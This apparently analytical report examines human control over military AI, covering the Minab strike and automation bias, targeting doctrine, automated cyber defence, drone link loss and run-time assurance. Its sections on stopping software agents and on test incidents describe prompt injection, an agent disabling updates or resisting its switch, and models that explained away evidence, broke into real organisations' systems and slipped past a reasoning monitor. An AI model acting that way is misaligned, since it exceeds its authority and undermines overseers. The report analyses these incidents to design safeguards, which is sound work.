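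Officials told the New York Times at the time that AI was an unlikely cause, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute the strike to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a distinct AI error. These accounts still look right about the origin of the mistake, but a later Bloomberg investigation, summarised by EconoTimes, gives the software a larger part in what followed. Its sources in the internal review said that Maven used the old label and recommended the site, among others, for the first day. Some staff at Central Command then trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. This does not mean that the software ordered the attack, and the retired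 general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person made the final call.

The targeting at Minab was not dynamic in the strict sense, because the building had stood in the same place for years. Ordinary record maintenance could have corrected its label at any time since 2016. A veto in the last minutes would probably have changed nothing, but an earlier override could have worked. Semafor reports that new walls and a separate entrance were visible from space, so an analyst who compared current and old satellite images would have had grounds to refuse, as would anyone who looked up the school online or read the 2019 note. Each of these checks takes minutes, which the first day's tempo may well have allowed, but somebody had to be responsible for doing them.

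Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, likewise consider it too narrow to ask only whether an AI system mistook the school for a military target. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an investigation would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and any accompanying AI output. The law of armed conflict makes commanders responsible for limiting civilian harm as far as feasible, whatever technology they use. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that the failure of precaution was so plain that it would be hard to deny that those who chose the target at least consciously accepted the risk. Because this argument concerns the conduct of people, it would hold even if Maven had played no part.

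### Measures against automation bias

The reported overconfidence in Maven is consistent with automation bias in a targeting cell, although a few unnamed sources can't establish how common it was. In the West Point experiment, cadets classified each aircraft themselves before they saw any advice, whereas a reviewer working through a list of recommendations in a targeting cell starts from the machine's answer. Such a reviewer may have no first opinion to defend, so the cadets' rate of switching to wrong advice could well underestimate how often reviewers accept wrong recommendations. The experiment didn't measure this difference because it had no group that saw the advice first.

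Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, lists three ideas from Eli Talbert: hide the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgment, require a one-sentence reason for each decision, and separate the person who finds a target from the one who authorises the attack. Wondrasek cites no trials of any of them. The first would make targeting cells work more like the experiment, and it seems the most promising because it at least forces the analyst to look at the picture. If an independent look takes a minute, it fits easily into 28.8 minutes but leaves only 12 of the 72 seconds for everything else.

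A written reason would help investigators later, but under pressure people may paste in the same sentence every time. Separating the finder from the authoriser can also cause information to be lost, as happened at Minab. One agency labelled the site, a different command struck it, and the analyst's doubt was not carried over between systems. Separation protects against a careless finder only if the authoriser can see the evidence, including any objections.

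The West Point experiment tested one measure, telling people how far testing of the AI adviser had progressed. Learning that testing is unfinished makes people rely less on the adviser in general, but it doesn't help them distinguish good recommendations from bad ones. Commanders need to make that distinction if they want fewer wrong strikes without losing the right ones.

Kane and Chaudhry want independent laboratories to measure how closely operators scrutinise recommendations at operational tempo. A force could run a simple version of this test in an exercise. Trainers would slip recommendations they know to be wrong into the queue, such as a school with an old military label, and count how many the reviewers reject. If reviewers catch 29 such errors in a row, their true catch rate is at least 90%, with 95% confidence. Trainers could repeat the test with 28.8 minutes for each review, then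 5.8 minutes and then 72 seconds, using fresh cases each time. A commander could use the results to judge how much faster the cell can work before reviewers start approving wrong recommendations. Trainers should also count the correct recommendations that reviewers reject, because a cell that rejected everything would otherwise appear to be the safest.

### The targeting doctrine revised in 2026

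In April 2026 the Defense Department approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine but did not publish it. The latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg obtained the new text and reported on it in June, and other outlets have relayed its account in somewhat different forms. According to Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, the existing rules assume that a human operator initiates each action, whereas the new text would have AI start some steps under a human supervisor. Wondrasek quotes the passage as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The text also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas, but by Wondrasek's account it gives no ethical guidelines for dealing with them.

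Wondrasek concludes that the human role shifts from starting strikes to monitoring them, with perhaps only seconds to veto one. The quoted words are too broad to establish this. In the launcher case, software that sends a drone back for a second look initiates an action under human monitoring but harms nobody. The same words would also cover software that passes an attack order to a crew unless the commander objects within ten seconds. A Defense Department official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders keep control of each engagement. That statement describes the tools in use now, but a doctrine also guides what officers may build and buy next.

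When reviewers fall behind, it matters whether every strike needs approval or strikes go ahead unless someone objects. Suppose 1,000 recommendations arrive in an hour and each of 20 reviewers takes four minutes per recommendation. They finish 300. The other 700 wait if approval is required, and some targets escape, but without that requirement they go ahead unreviewed. Proceeding unless someone objects is often sensible for the steps before an attack, such as pointing sensors and matching reports. For the attack itself, it would lead to unchecked strikes whenever there were too few reviewers. The published version of the doctrine, if one appears, should specify which steps the new wording covers.

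### What faster targeting can protect

There is a serious case for speed. Suppose a truck-mounted launcher fires on a town every 40 minutes. If people need 45 minutes to find it and fix its position by hand, and another 15 to review the strike, the crew fires at least one more salvo. If software does the first part in 5 minutes, the process takes 20, and the reviewers still have their 15. This makes the people in the town and any soldiers within range safer. The approval is also based on more recent information, which lowers the risk that a family has stopped beside the truck since anyone last looked.

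Faster processing could also protect people near a target. Wondrasek cites Craig Douglas Albert's idea that staff supervising an AI system could watch for changes, such as civilians suddenly surrounding a target, and better estimate harm. Software that compares satellite images might have detected the new wall at Minab, and a properly connected database would have shown the 2019 note to whoever opened the file. Targeting by people alone can also fail. Lawfare cites the American strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after a misidentification, and argues that the use of AI in targeting is not the real problem at Minab.

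Some officers add that rivals will not wait. The retired lieutenant general Ross Coffman told Schogol, of the military news site Task & Purpose, that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace people with AI, for example in weapons that fire automatically when a sensor detects movement. An enemy that decides faster can win engagements, but this is mainly a reason to speed up the steps that software does well. It does not justify shortening the check on whether a building is a school, because a building does not move.

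A force can use the time that AI saves to check targets or to strike more of them, and in the Iran campaign much of it evidently went to striking more. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) puts the number of targets struck at more than 13,000. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut the preparation of target lists from hours to minutes, while the specialists who might have asked about the school did not assess it. Nobody has published figures that would show whether faster targeting reduced civilian deaths per strike. A force that claims it did could support the claim by recording how many minutes each review took, how many recommendations reviewers rejected, and how many strikes turned out to have hit the wrong target. In a future war, a commander could then set a minimum review time for each kind of target and let the number of reviewers on duty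 determine the pace of strikes.

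## Stopping and reversing automated cyber responses

Network defenders can rarely set a minimum review time and slow their response to match, as a targeting cell can with its strikes, because the intruder determines how quickly they must act. They let software respond first and keep control mainly by making sure they can undo what it did.

### How fast intruders move

An intruder usually gets in through one machine or account and then spreads to others. The security company CrowdStrike calls the time between entry and spread the breakout time. Its *Global Threat Report* (2026) gives an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, and a minimum of 27 seconds. In one case, the intruders began copying data out within four minutes of entry. SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* cites incident-response data in which the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft in 72 minutes,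 down from 285 a year earlier.

Suppose an alarm sounds at the moment of entry, and an analyst takes 5 minutes to get to it, 10 to understand it, 3 to decide and 1 to disconnect the machine. The total of 19 minutes is less than the average breakout time, but too long to stop an intruder who breaks out in four minutes. Software can disconnect the machine within seconds of the alarm.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports an even shorter time, based on the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. When one criminal group broke in and passed its access to another, the median time to the handover was 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. This figure measures the time to a handover, not the time attackers take to spread through the network. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in itself. Handovers occurred in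 only 9% of the investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Spies work much more slowly, and in Mandiant's espionage cases they had been inside for a median of 122 days before anyone noticed. Disconnecting one machine within seconds does little to stop them and may warn them to hide elsewhere, so analysts may do better to watch for a few days, find every machine involved and disconnect them all at once. Defenders of a military network have to prepare for both kinds of intruder, who may be the same people, because a state that has spied for months could start wiping disks on the first day of a war.

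### Six responses, from easiest to hardest to undo

| Response | How to undo it | What may stay lost | Who should start it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert an analyst | Close the alert | The analyst's time | Software |
| Isolate one machine | Reconnect it, usually within minutes | Whatever the machine should have done meanwhile | Software, except on a protected list of machines |
| Revoke credentials | Issue new ones, in minutes to hours | The work of everyone who used the account | Software for one ordinary account, a person for administrators and shared accounts |
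| Block a network segment | Remove the block, usually within minutes | The work of everyone on the segment | A person, or software under conditions a commander approved beforehand |
| Install a patch | Reinstall the old version, in hours, if the system restarts at all | Time offline, and sometimes data | A person, after a trial on a few machines |
| Act outside one's own network | Often impossible | Other people's systems, and perhaps peace with another state | A person with specific authority |

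An automated response can do harm even if it is easy to reverse. Removing a block on a network segment takes one command, but two hundred people may have lost their connection in the meantime. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends classifying a software agent's actions by impact and likelihood as well as reversibility. It calls for human approval of actions where a mistake could have serious consequences, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

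Isolating a single machine from the network is the response best suited to automation, because it cuts off the intruder but leaves the machine running, so investigators can examine its memory. Defenders need to keep a separate management channel open, or someone will have to travel to a remote outpost to reconnect a laptop. Machines whose absence could kill people within minutes, such as those that carry an air-defence unit's radar feed, should be on a protected list. The software only raises an alert for machines on this list, so someone who can judge the alert must be on duty at all hours.

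Defenders locking an account need to cancel its session cookies and access tokens as well as change its password. Kutscher describes intruders who steal these small files, which keep a user logged in and can keep working after the password changes. Locking many accounts at once also helps criminals who telephone help desks, pose as employees and ask for new passwords, because staff with 500 genuine callers in the queue will check each caller less carefully.

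A commander could allow software to block a network segment if, say, twenty machines on it start encrypting their files within one minute. The block might lapse after 15 minutes unless a person renews it, so that a mistaken block ends even if nobody notices it. The software would have to alert that person well before the deadline, because a real attack would resume once the block lapsed.

### Why most alarms are false

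Automatic responses have to be mild because attacks are so rare among the events a detector examines. Take a network with a million events a day, of which 10 are attacks. The detector catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else:

real alarms = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

At about 1,009 alarms a day, one arrives every 86 seconds, and only one in 112 is real. If each takes ten minutes to check, seven analysts must be on duty at all times to find nine of the day's ten attacks, because the tenth raises no alarm.

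Catching every attack would add only one real alarm, whereas reducing false alarms helps far more. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% would produce 109 alarms, about 8% of them real, and a rate of 0.001% would produce 19, nearly half of them real. Large security operations therefore have to filter in stages. CrowdStrike's hunting team analyses around seven trillion events a day, according to Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026), and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would give it seven billion false alarms a day.

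A second check could test each of the 1,009 alarms against more information, such as whether the user is on leave. If it passes 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 8 real and 10 false alarms remain, but two attacks in ten now go unnoticed instead of one. These figures also depend on the two checks making unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. For example, both could misclassify a nightly backup that copies large files as data theft.

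Suppose the software acts on every alarm from the first detector, and the 1,000 false alarms a day are spread evenly across a network of 10,000 machines in 50 segments of 200. If each false alarm isolates one machine for 30 minutes, about 21 machines, or 0.2% of the network, are offline at any moment, which most forces could tolerate. If each one blocks a whole segment for 30 minutes, every segment is blocked 20 times a day and could be offline for up to ten hours. If the software wipes and rebuilds each suspect machine, it erases 1,000 healthy machines a day. With the same detector and the same errors, the first policy would be a nuisance, but the other two would disrupt the network as an enemy attack might.

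Kutscher advises defenders to treat even routine malware alerts as high-priority signs of a second intrusion. Software can do this a thousand times a day, which people can't, as long as the response is no more severe than isolating one machine.

An enemy who learns how the software responds may set off false alarms to make the defenders disconnect their own systems. A cap on automatic isolations limits the damage. About 42 false alarms arrive in an average hour, so a cap of 60 isolations an hour would seldom interfere on a normal day. Once the cap is reached, the software only sends alerts, and a person decides whether to raise the cap. A fast-spreading attack would also reach the cap, so that person has to answer within a minute or two.

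The 0.1% figure is uncertain until a force has measured it on its own traffic. *Digital Sovereignty Control Framework for Military AI-based Cyber Security* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) reviews 52 articles on the data behind military cyber AI, and several of the datasets it describes contain simulated or artificially generated attacks. A detector that does well on these may do worse on a headquarters network during an exercise. CrowdStrike's *Threat Hunting Report* (2026) also found that AI agents set off 2.5 times as many leads for its hunters as human activity did, which makes it harder to tell an attack from one of the defenders' own agents doing its job.

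### Patching in a hurry

A patch fixes a flaw that intruders can exploit, so defenders are under pressure to install it fast. In the first half of 2026, CrowdStrike found that 88% of attacks on flaws with published demonstration code came within 48 hours of the code's publication. But a patch also changes software that other systems depend on, and sometimes a machine does not come back online after the update.

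In November 2026 a run of outages showed how much a faulty change can disrupt. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report, give the official explanations:

| Date | What failed | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and workplace tools, worldwide | A server upgrade failed, in part because of a "latent defect" in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer |
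| 13 November | The Federal Aviation Administration's network, which grounded flights nationwide for over four hours | A malfunction in the network |
| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update |
| 17 November | A National Security Agency (NSA) network for classified information | The network went offline "during scheduled routine maintenance" |

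The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that hostile actors caused them. The companies likewise said they had no evidence of a link or a cyberattack, and Microsoft added that its outage did not stem from AI. (An intruder did breach an unclassified CIA system around the same time, an unnamed source told the AP, but that was a separate event.)

The case for blaming hurried patching rests on what happened at the NSA. In October AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and the authorities urged everyone to update. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" after that patching and that this had happened at the NSA. His account is compatible with the agency's own, since patching is a normal part of maintenance. Hurried patching doesn't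 fit Microsoft's fix, because the company had been installing it for months.

Installing a patch in stages would limit this kind of damage. Suppose a patch stops one machine in twenty from restarting. A force that patches all 10,000 machines at once loses 500 of them. If it tries the patch on a test copy for 4 hours and then on 500 machines for 12, it loses about 25, learns what is wrong, and still has 32 of the 48 hours left. Staging would probably not have caught Microsoft's defect, which lay dormant for months, so defenders also need to be able to roll back to the earlier version that worked. Rolling back reopens the hole that the patch closed, so they have to protect the machine another way until a better patch arrives, for instance by cutting its access to the internet.

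Fast patching has limited value. Mandiant estimates that attackers in 2025 exploited a flaw on average seven days before its patch came out. AI also doesn't make unattended patching safe yet, according to Justin Cappos of New York University, who told the AP that AI is better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them.

### Acting outside one's own network

Attackers commonly work through machines they have taken over, so the computer an attack comes from may belong to a hospital in a neutral country. A defender who disables that computer cannot restore it by changing settings on their own systems.

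The Department of Defense weapons directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", although it covers autonomous weapons that use non-kinetic force. It therefore applies to a vehicle-mounted jammer that selects and blinds a radar, but not to software that disables the same radar through a network. The software is not subject to the directive's senior review or its rule on stopping.

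Other rules fill part of the gap, and the main one for offensive operations is National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 of August 2018. According to the law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, it set up a review and approval process and delegated authority to the defense secretary so that US Cyber Command could act faster. The text is classified, so the public can't tell whether it limits what software may do without a person. Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*, which relays a Nextgov/FCW report, says the administration planned to re-examine the memorandum. A newer memorandum sets a more visible limit on private firms, which need the government's express written approval before they carry out such operations.

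The order on national security systems mentioned earlier sets the security standards for defence, and a new policy committee will help arrange an assessment of how well those systems are protected, according to a White House fact sheet. The Defense Department's AI principles cover its AI capabilities in general, so their off-switch requirement should also apply to cyber defence. The law of armed conflict also governs cyber attacks in war. None of the public rules specifies which cyber responses need a person's approval, so a force has to write that list itself and should put action outside its own network at the top.

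### Stopping a software agent

The five-country guidance advises organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but defending a military network is both risky and sensitive. However, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote in July that agents could become a powerful "force multiplier" for defenders. Some forces will use them because intruders need only minutes to act, and those forces will need a way to stop an agent that goes wrong.

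An agent might mistake traffic from a staff exercise for an attack and isolate a machine every ten seconds. If the duty officer takes four minutes to notice the problem, understand it and decide what to do, 24 machines will be offline by then.

The officer first withdraws the agent's credentials, the keys and tokens it uses to give orders to other systems. How quickly this stops the agent depends on how those systems were designed to check credentials. If they check every request with a central server, the agent loses access immediately. If they accept a token until it expires, the agent can isolate another 360 machines with a one-hour token, or 30 with a five-minute token.

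Next the officer cuts the agent's network access, in case the first step missed something, such as a tool with its own password. Some agents can also start other agents, so the officer doesn't know how many connections to cut without a register. The guidance recommends registering every agent and its keys, and denying access to any unlisted agent.

Before repairing anything, the team copies the logs, the agent's instructions and its stored memory, because restoring a system can overwrite the evidence. The logs show which 24 machines to reconnect and whether the agent did anything else. They are unreliable if the agent could edit them, so the guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs. They also need to cover the whole intrusion, but Kutscher reports intrusions that lasted nearly 400 days at organisations that usually delete logs after 90.

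Finally, the team returns the agent and everything it changed to their earlier state. The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technology standards for the Australian government, describes the goal as the "last known safe state". Reconnecting all 24 machines without checking them would be a mistake, since the agent may have been right to disconnect one of them. Restoring files depends on backups, which ransomware groups now deliberately destroy. Kutscher recommends keeping backups apart from the organisation's normal accounts, in storage that nobody can alter. The agent should have no access to them either. Until the agent is fit to return, the team falls back on simple fixed rules and more analysts on shift.

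All these switches must be outside the agent. If stopping the agent means sending it a message, the stop depends on the component that has failed. An attacker may have taken control of the agent by planting instructions in an email or file that it reads (prompt injection). The agent may also treat the switch as an obstacle to its task. The guidance gives the example of an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. A model can also have hidden behaviour that no test has triggered. The server that checks credentials, the network equipment and the log store should therefore run under administrators' accounts that the agent cannot use or change.

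Anyone who seizes an external switch can use it to turn off the defence. Requiring two people to operate the switch makes this harder, but it also slows legitimate use. In the example, each minute of delay affects six more machines, which seems acceptable but may not be if the agent can delete data.

### When models under test reached real systems

In 2026 several AI companies learned how far an agent can get when only its instructions limit it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises that required them to break into a practice target. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because an outside partner had misconfigured the test environment. Most of Anthropic's usual protections against misuse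 were off, as is standard in such tests.

The models mostly explained away the signs that the systems were real. One recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. Another stopped after concluding that it was on the real internet, but it carried on in most of the re-runs that Anthropic started from earlier points in the same record.

Monitoring also had gaps. Anthropic found the cases by searching old records, and its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a January case that came to light only in August. The company later tried its newer monitors on the three cases it had studied in depth. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. One type that reads a model's written reasoning missed the most serious case, because the model had described its surroundings there as simulated. A force that monitors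 an agent should check the agent's actions against independent records and give less weight to the agent's own explanation.

Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That is probably right for these four cases, but isolation can also fail. The Australian Signals Directorate reports that models in an OpenAI test got out of their test environment partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the internet in a separate British government test, in which the testers had deliberately given it access.

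These were attack exercises with safeguards off, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary defensive agent would misbehave. They do resemble military use, because a force that trains agents for cyber operations would also have to remove safeguards that block such work. The exercises at Anthropic ran for roughly 10 to 34 hours each. A person who checked once an hour and could cut the connection would have had at least nine chances to stop each one.

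## Taking over unmanned vehicles when links or satellite navigation fail

A drone keeps flying when it loses its radio link, unlike a software agent, which may stop when disconnected. Operators can no longer override the drone by radio, and jamming that cuts the link often also blocks the satellite signals the drone uses to find its position. What it does next depends on the instructions loaded before launch and on how well it can navigate and avoid accidents on its own.

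### What an operator can still command

A jammer drowns out signals at the receiver, so its effect depends on where it is. A jammer near the target blocks the drone's receiver, and the operator may still see video but can't steer. One near the crew blocks the video, though the operator may still be able to steer the drone without seeing what it is doing. If both directions fail, the operator can try another frequency, a relay drone, a satellite link or, on some small drones, a fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind the aircraft.

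CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with drone makers and Ukrainian officials, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment and reach 200–300 metres, and larger ones that reach much farther. Ukrainian jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones too, and hills can also block the radio signal.

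Operators sometimes get a warning before they lose the link. With VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting module, the pilot's screen shows the signal-to-noise ratio. When the link starts to fail, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds altitude, speed and direction. At an assumed 20 metres per second, the drone would cross a jammed circle 600 metres wide in 30 seconds, and the pilot would regain control on the far side.

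If the link fails without warning, the vehicle can only do what someone chose before launch. The main options suit some vehicles better than others:

| Behaviour | Reconnaissance drone | Armed drone | Uncrewed boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Often worthwhile if it records on board | Only towards a target a person has already selected, and only briefly | Reasonable on empty water, dangerous near shipping |
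| Loiter | Gives the link time to recover but drains the battery | Keeps a chance to cancel, with a live weapon overhead | Uses little fuel, but currents move it and other vessels must avoid it |
| Return | The usual choice, though it can lead the enemy to the crew | Safe for the crew only with a disarmed warhead | May take hours, through the same traffic |
| Land or stop | The enemy may capture the camera, the footage and the model | Leaves explosives where anyone may find them | Leaves an obstacle that others can hit or board |
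| Disarm | No weapon, but it can erase its data | Should come before returning or landing | The same if armed |

Someone also has to set how long the vehicle waits before it reacts. Links often drop out for a second or two, and a drone that turned back each time would never arrive. But a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 600 metres if it waits 30 seconds. The best response can also change along the route. An armed drone might return if it loses the link over its own side's territory, continue if it is already closing on a tank that the operator selected, and disarm if it is over a town. These choices affect the risk to people, so a commander should make them rather than accept the manufacturer's defaults.

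The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense weapons directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that they would not select new targets after communications failed. Senator Schiff's bill would put a similar ban into law. It can be hard to establish afterwards what a weapon did without a link, as a dispute over Libya shows. A 2021 UN report described the possible use there of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against convoys and retreating fighters, with no data connection to an operator. According to Just Security, some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously, which its maker disputes. A record of what each crew had set its drones to do on losing the link would help settle such cases.

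### How far a vehicle can go without satellites

"Return" is only useful if the vehicle knows where it is. Without satellites, it relies first on inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Software adds up the acceleration to get speed, and adds up the speed to get position. No enemy can jam this, but the software adds up the sensors' errors as well. If an accelerometer has a constant error, or bias, *b*, the speed is wrong by *b* × *t* after *t* seconds, and the position is wrong by

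position error = ½ × *b* × *t*²

A bias of 0.01 m/s² is about a thousandth of gravity. It produces an error of 18 metres after one minute and 450 metres after five, because five times the time means 25 times the error. Turned round, the formula gives the longest a vehicle can go without a fix, meaning an independent measurement of its position:

longest time without a fix = √(2 × tolerable error ÷ *b*)

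| Tolerable error | Bias of 0.01 m/s² | Bias of 0.001 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 18 metres | 1 minute | 3 minutes 10 seconds |
| 50 metres | 1 minute 40 seconds | 5 minutes 16 seconds |
| 200 metres | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 10 minutes 32 seconds |
| 450 metres | 5 minutes | 15 minutes 49 seconds |

A sensor ten times as good buys only about three times as long.

Suppose a reconnaissance drone loses satellite navigation as it enters a jammed area at 25 metres per second. It will pick up the signal again if it leaves the way it came, but it has to stay within 200 metres of its planned path to avoid its own side's air defences. That allows 200 seconds in total, so it must turn round after 100, when it is 2.5 km in. The error at that point is only 50 metres, and nothing on the screen looks wrong. With a wind of 5 metres per second behind it on the way in, it has to turn after 80 seconds, because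 the way back will take 120. If the radio link is down as well, nobody can send the order to turn, so the time limit has to be on board. (Turning round also turns the bias, which cancels part of the error. A planner shouldn't rely on this, because the formula leaves out errors in the rotation sensors, which grow even faster.)

An armed drone has less time. If it is flying to the coordinates of a truck parked 60 metres from a farmhouse, its error can reach 60 metres after 110 seconds. If the commander wants to keep the error below 15 metres, the drone has 55 seconds. After that, it should abandon the attack unless it gets a position fix or its camera has locked on to a target that a person selected.

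A drone without satellite navigation can find its position by comparing its camera's view of the ground with satellite images stored on board. Ukraine's long-range strike drones do this, and an industry representative told CSIS that they also carry basic AI for navigation and against jamming. They have to cross a strip of Russian jamming 60 km wide. At an assumed 50 metres per second, the crossing takes 20 minutes, and a drone relying only on inertial sensors with a bias of 0.01 m/s² would end up 7.2 km off course. If the software finds a match once a minute and corrects both speed and position, the error stays near 18 metres, plus any error in the match itself. The software has little to match in fog or over fresh snow or open water.

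A camera can also track how the ground moves from one frame to the next. This method, called visual odometry, needs no stored map, but small errors still build up. The American company Skydio told CSIS that its version originally worked only below 30 metres, because higher up there were too few visual features for stable navigation. The company said it now works up to 300 metres.

Software can also check the sensors against each other. If the satellite receiver reports a jump of 300 metres within one second and the accelerometers registered nothing, someone is probably spoofing the signal, and the software should ignore it. An enemy can evade this check by shifting the false position slowly enough to stay within the error that the software expects from its inertial sensors. A camera fix would expose the shift, which is a good reason to take fixes even while satellite navigation seems to work.

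Losing satellite data is a problem for crewed aircraft too. Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha* recounts that in December 2020 an American pilot, Captain Durwood Jones, lost satellite tracking data shortly after taking off at night and began an in-flight alignment to deal with it. He died when his F-16 crashed in a Michigan forest.

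### Results from Ukraine

The best-known figures on how much autonomous navigation helps in combat come from Ukraine. CSIS reports that it raised the share of successful drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS got these figures from interviews and says that several people in different military organisations and companies agreed on them. Some of those companies sell the equipment, and CSIS cites no trial comparing similar crews with and without it. It is also unclear whether both figures count every drone launched or only those that got close enough to see a target.

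CSIS describes the improvement as three to four times, but the ranges it gives imply between 3.5 times (20% to 70%) and eight times (10% to 80%). Front-line operators told CSIS that very skilled pilots succeed in 30–50% of missions without the new guidance, so their gain would be closer to double. CSIS also reports that a target now often takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. This is consistent with the success rates, since a hit takes about eight drones on average at 12% and 1.3 at 75%. It is therefore believable that the guidance raises success rates, though not by the exact amount reported.

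Software steers most of these drones only during the last part of the flight. In a demonstration by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot found a moving truck and flipped a switch, and the software drew a red square around the truck and took over the steering. The module costs around $50–100. ZIR, another Ukrainian maker, says its product locks on from 1 km away, follows targets moving at up to 64 km/h and hits within about 90 cm. CSIS is more cautious about current systems in general, saying they will probably hit a tank or a trench, but not necessarily its most vulnerable point.

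With lock-on, the last human decision comes earlier. At 20 metres per second, a drone that locks on from 1 km away flies for another 50 seconds. If a jammer at the target has a range of 300 metres, the pilot can correct the drone's course until the last 15 seconds. With a long-range jammer, the pilot may have no control for all 50. Before confirming a target, the pilot therefore has to consider who might arrive beside it in the next minute.

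The American company Shield AI told CSIS that its longer-range V-BAT reconnaissance drone kept working in a 2024 trial with seven powerful jammers running. On a later flight, it went 95 km into contested territory and found a Russian air-defence battery, which Ukrainian rocket artillery then struck. Ukraine's Lyutyi strike drone reportedly accounts for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. It flies parts of its route autonomously, but a person mostly steers the final approach, and officials would not tell CSIS how they keep the link open.

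### A simple controller that guards a learned one

A vehicle that its operators cannot contact also needs protection from its own software. Engineers increasingly train controllers instead of programming every response, and some of these controllers now fly fighter aircraft. In 2026, AI agents using live infrared data directed 27 intercepts over eight flights of the X-62 VISTA, a US Air Force test jet, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). Engineers usually cannot prove that such a controller will never fly into the ground. Run-time assurance avoids the need for that proof by adding a second, much simpler controller that engineers can test thoroughly. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains how it works.

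For example, an uncrewed boat might be heading for a moored barge at 15 metres per second. The learned controller proposes a rudder and throttle setting many times a second. A monitor reads the boat's position and speed and calculates where the boat would stop if it followed the proposal for a moment and then braked as hard as possible. If it would stop short of the barge, the monitor passes the proposal on unchanged. Otherwise, the backup controller brakes. The learned controller regains control once the danger is over.

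The monitor has to act before the boat reaches the limit. A boat travelling at 15 m/s that can slow by 1.5 m/s every second needs 15² ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 75 metres to stop, and a one-second delay adds another 15 metres. The backup therefore has to take over at least 90 metres from the barge. At 40 metres, a collision is already certain unless the boat can steer around the barge.

This arrangement works regardless of how the learned controller works internally. Engineers can retrain the controller without verifying the guard again, but they still have to check that the retrained controller does its job. Hobbs and colleagues warn that even with the guard, some confidence in the main controller is still necessary.

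The best-known guard, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects human pilots. It has been on American F-16s since 2014 and on F-35s since 2019. The system compares the path of a possible recovery with a digital terrain map. If that path, with a safety buffer, would touch the ground, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up. On the F-16 it pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity.

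In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed the student three times to recover. The radio link worked and the order was correct, but the student was unconscious and could not carry it out. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground, roughly three seconds from impact at that rate of descent.

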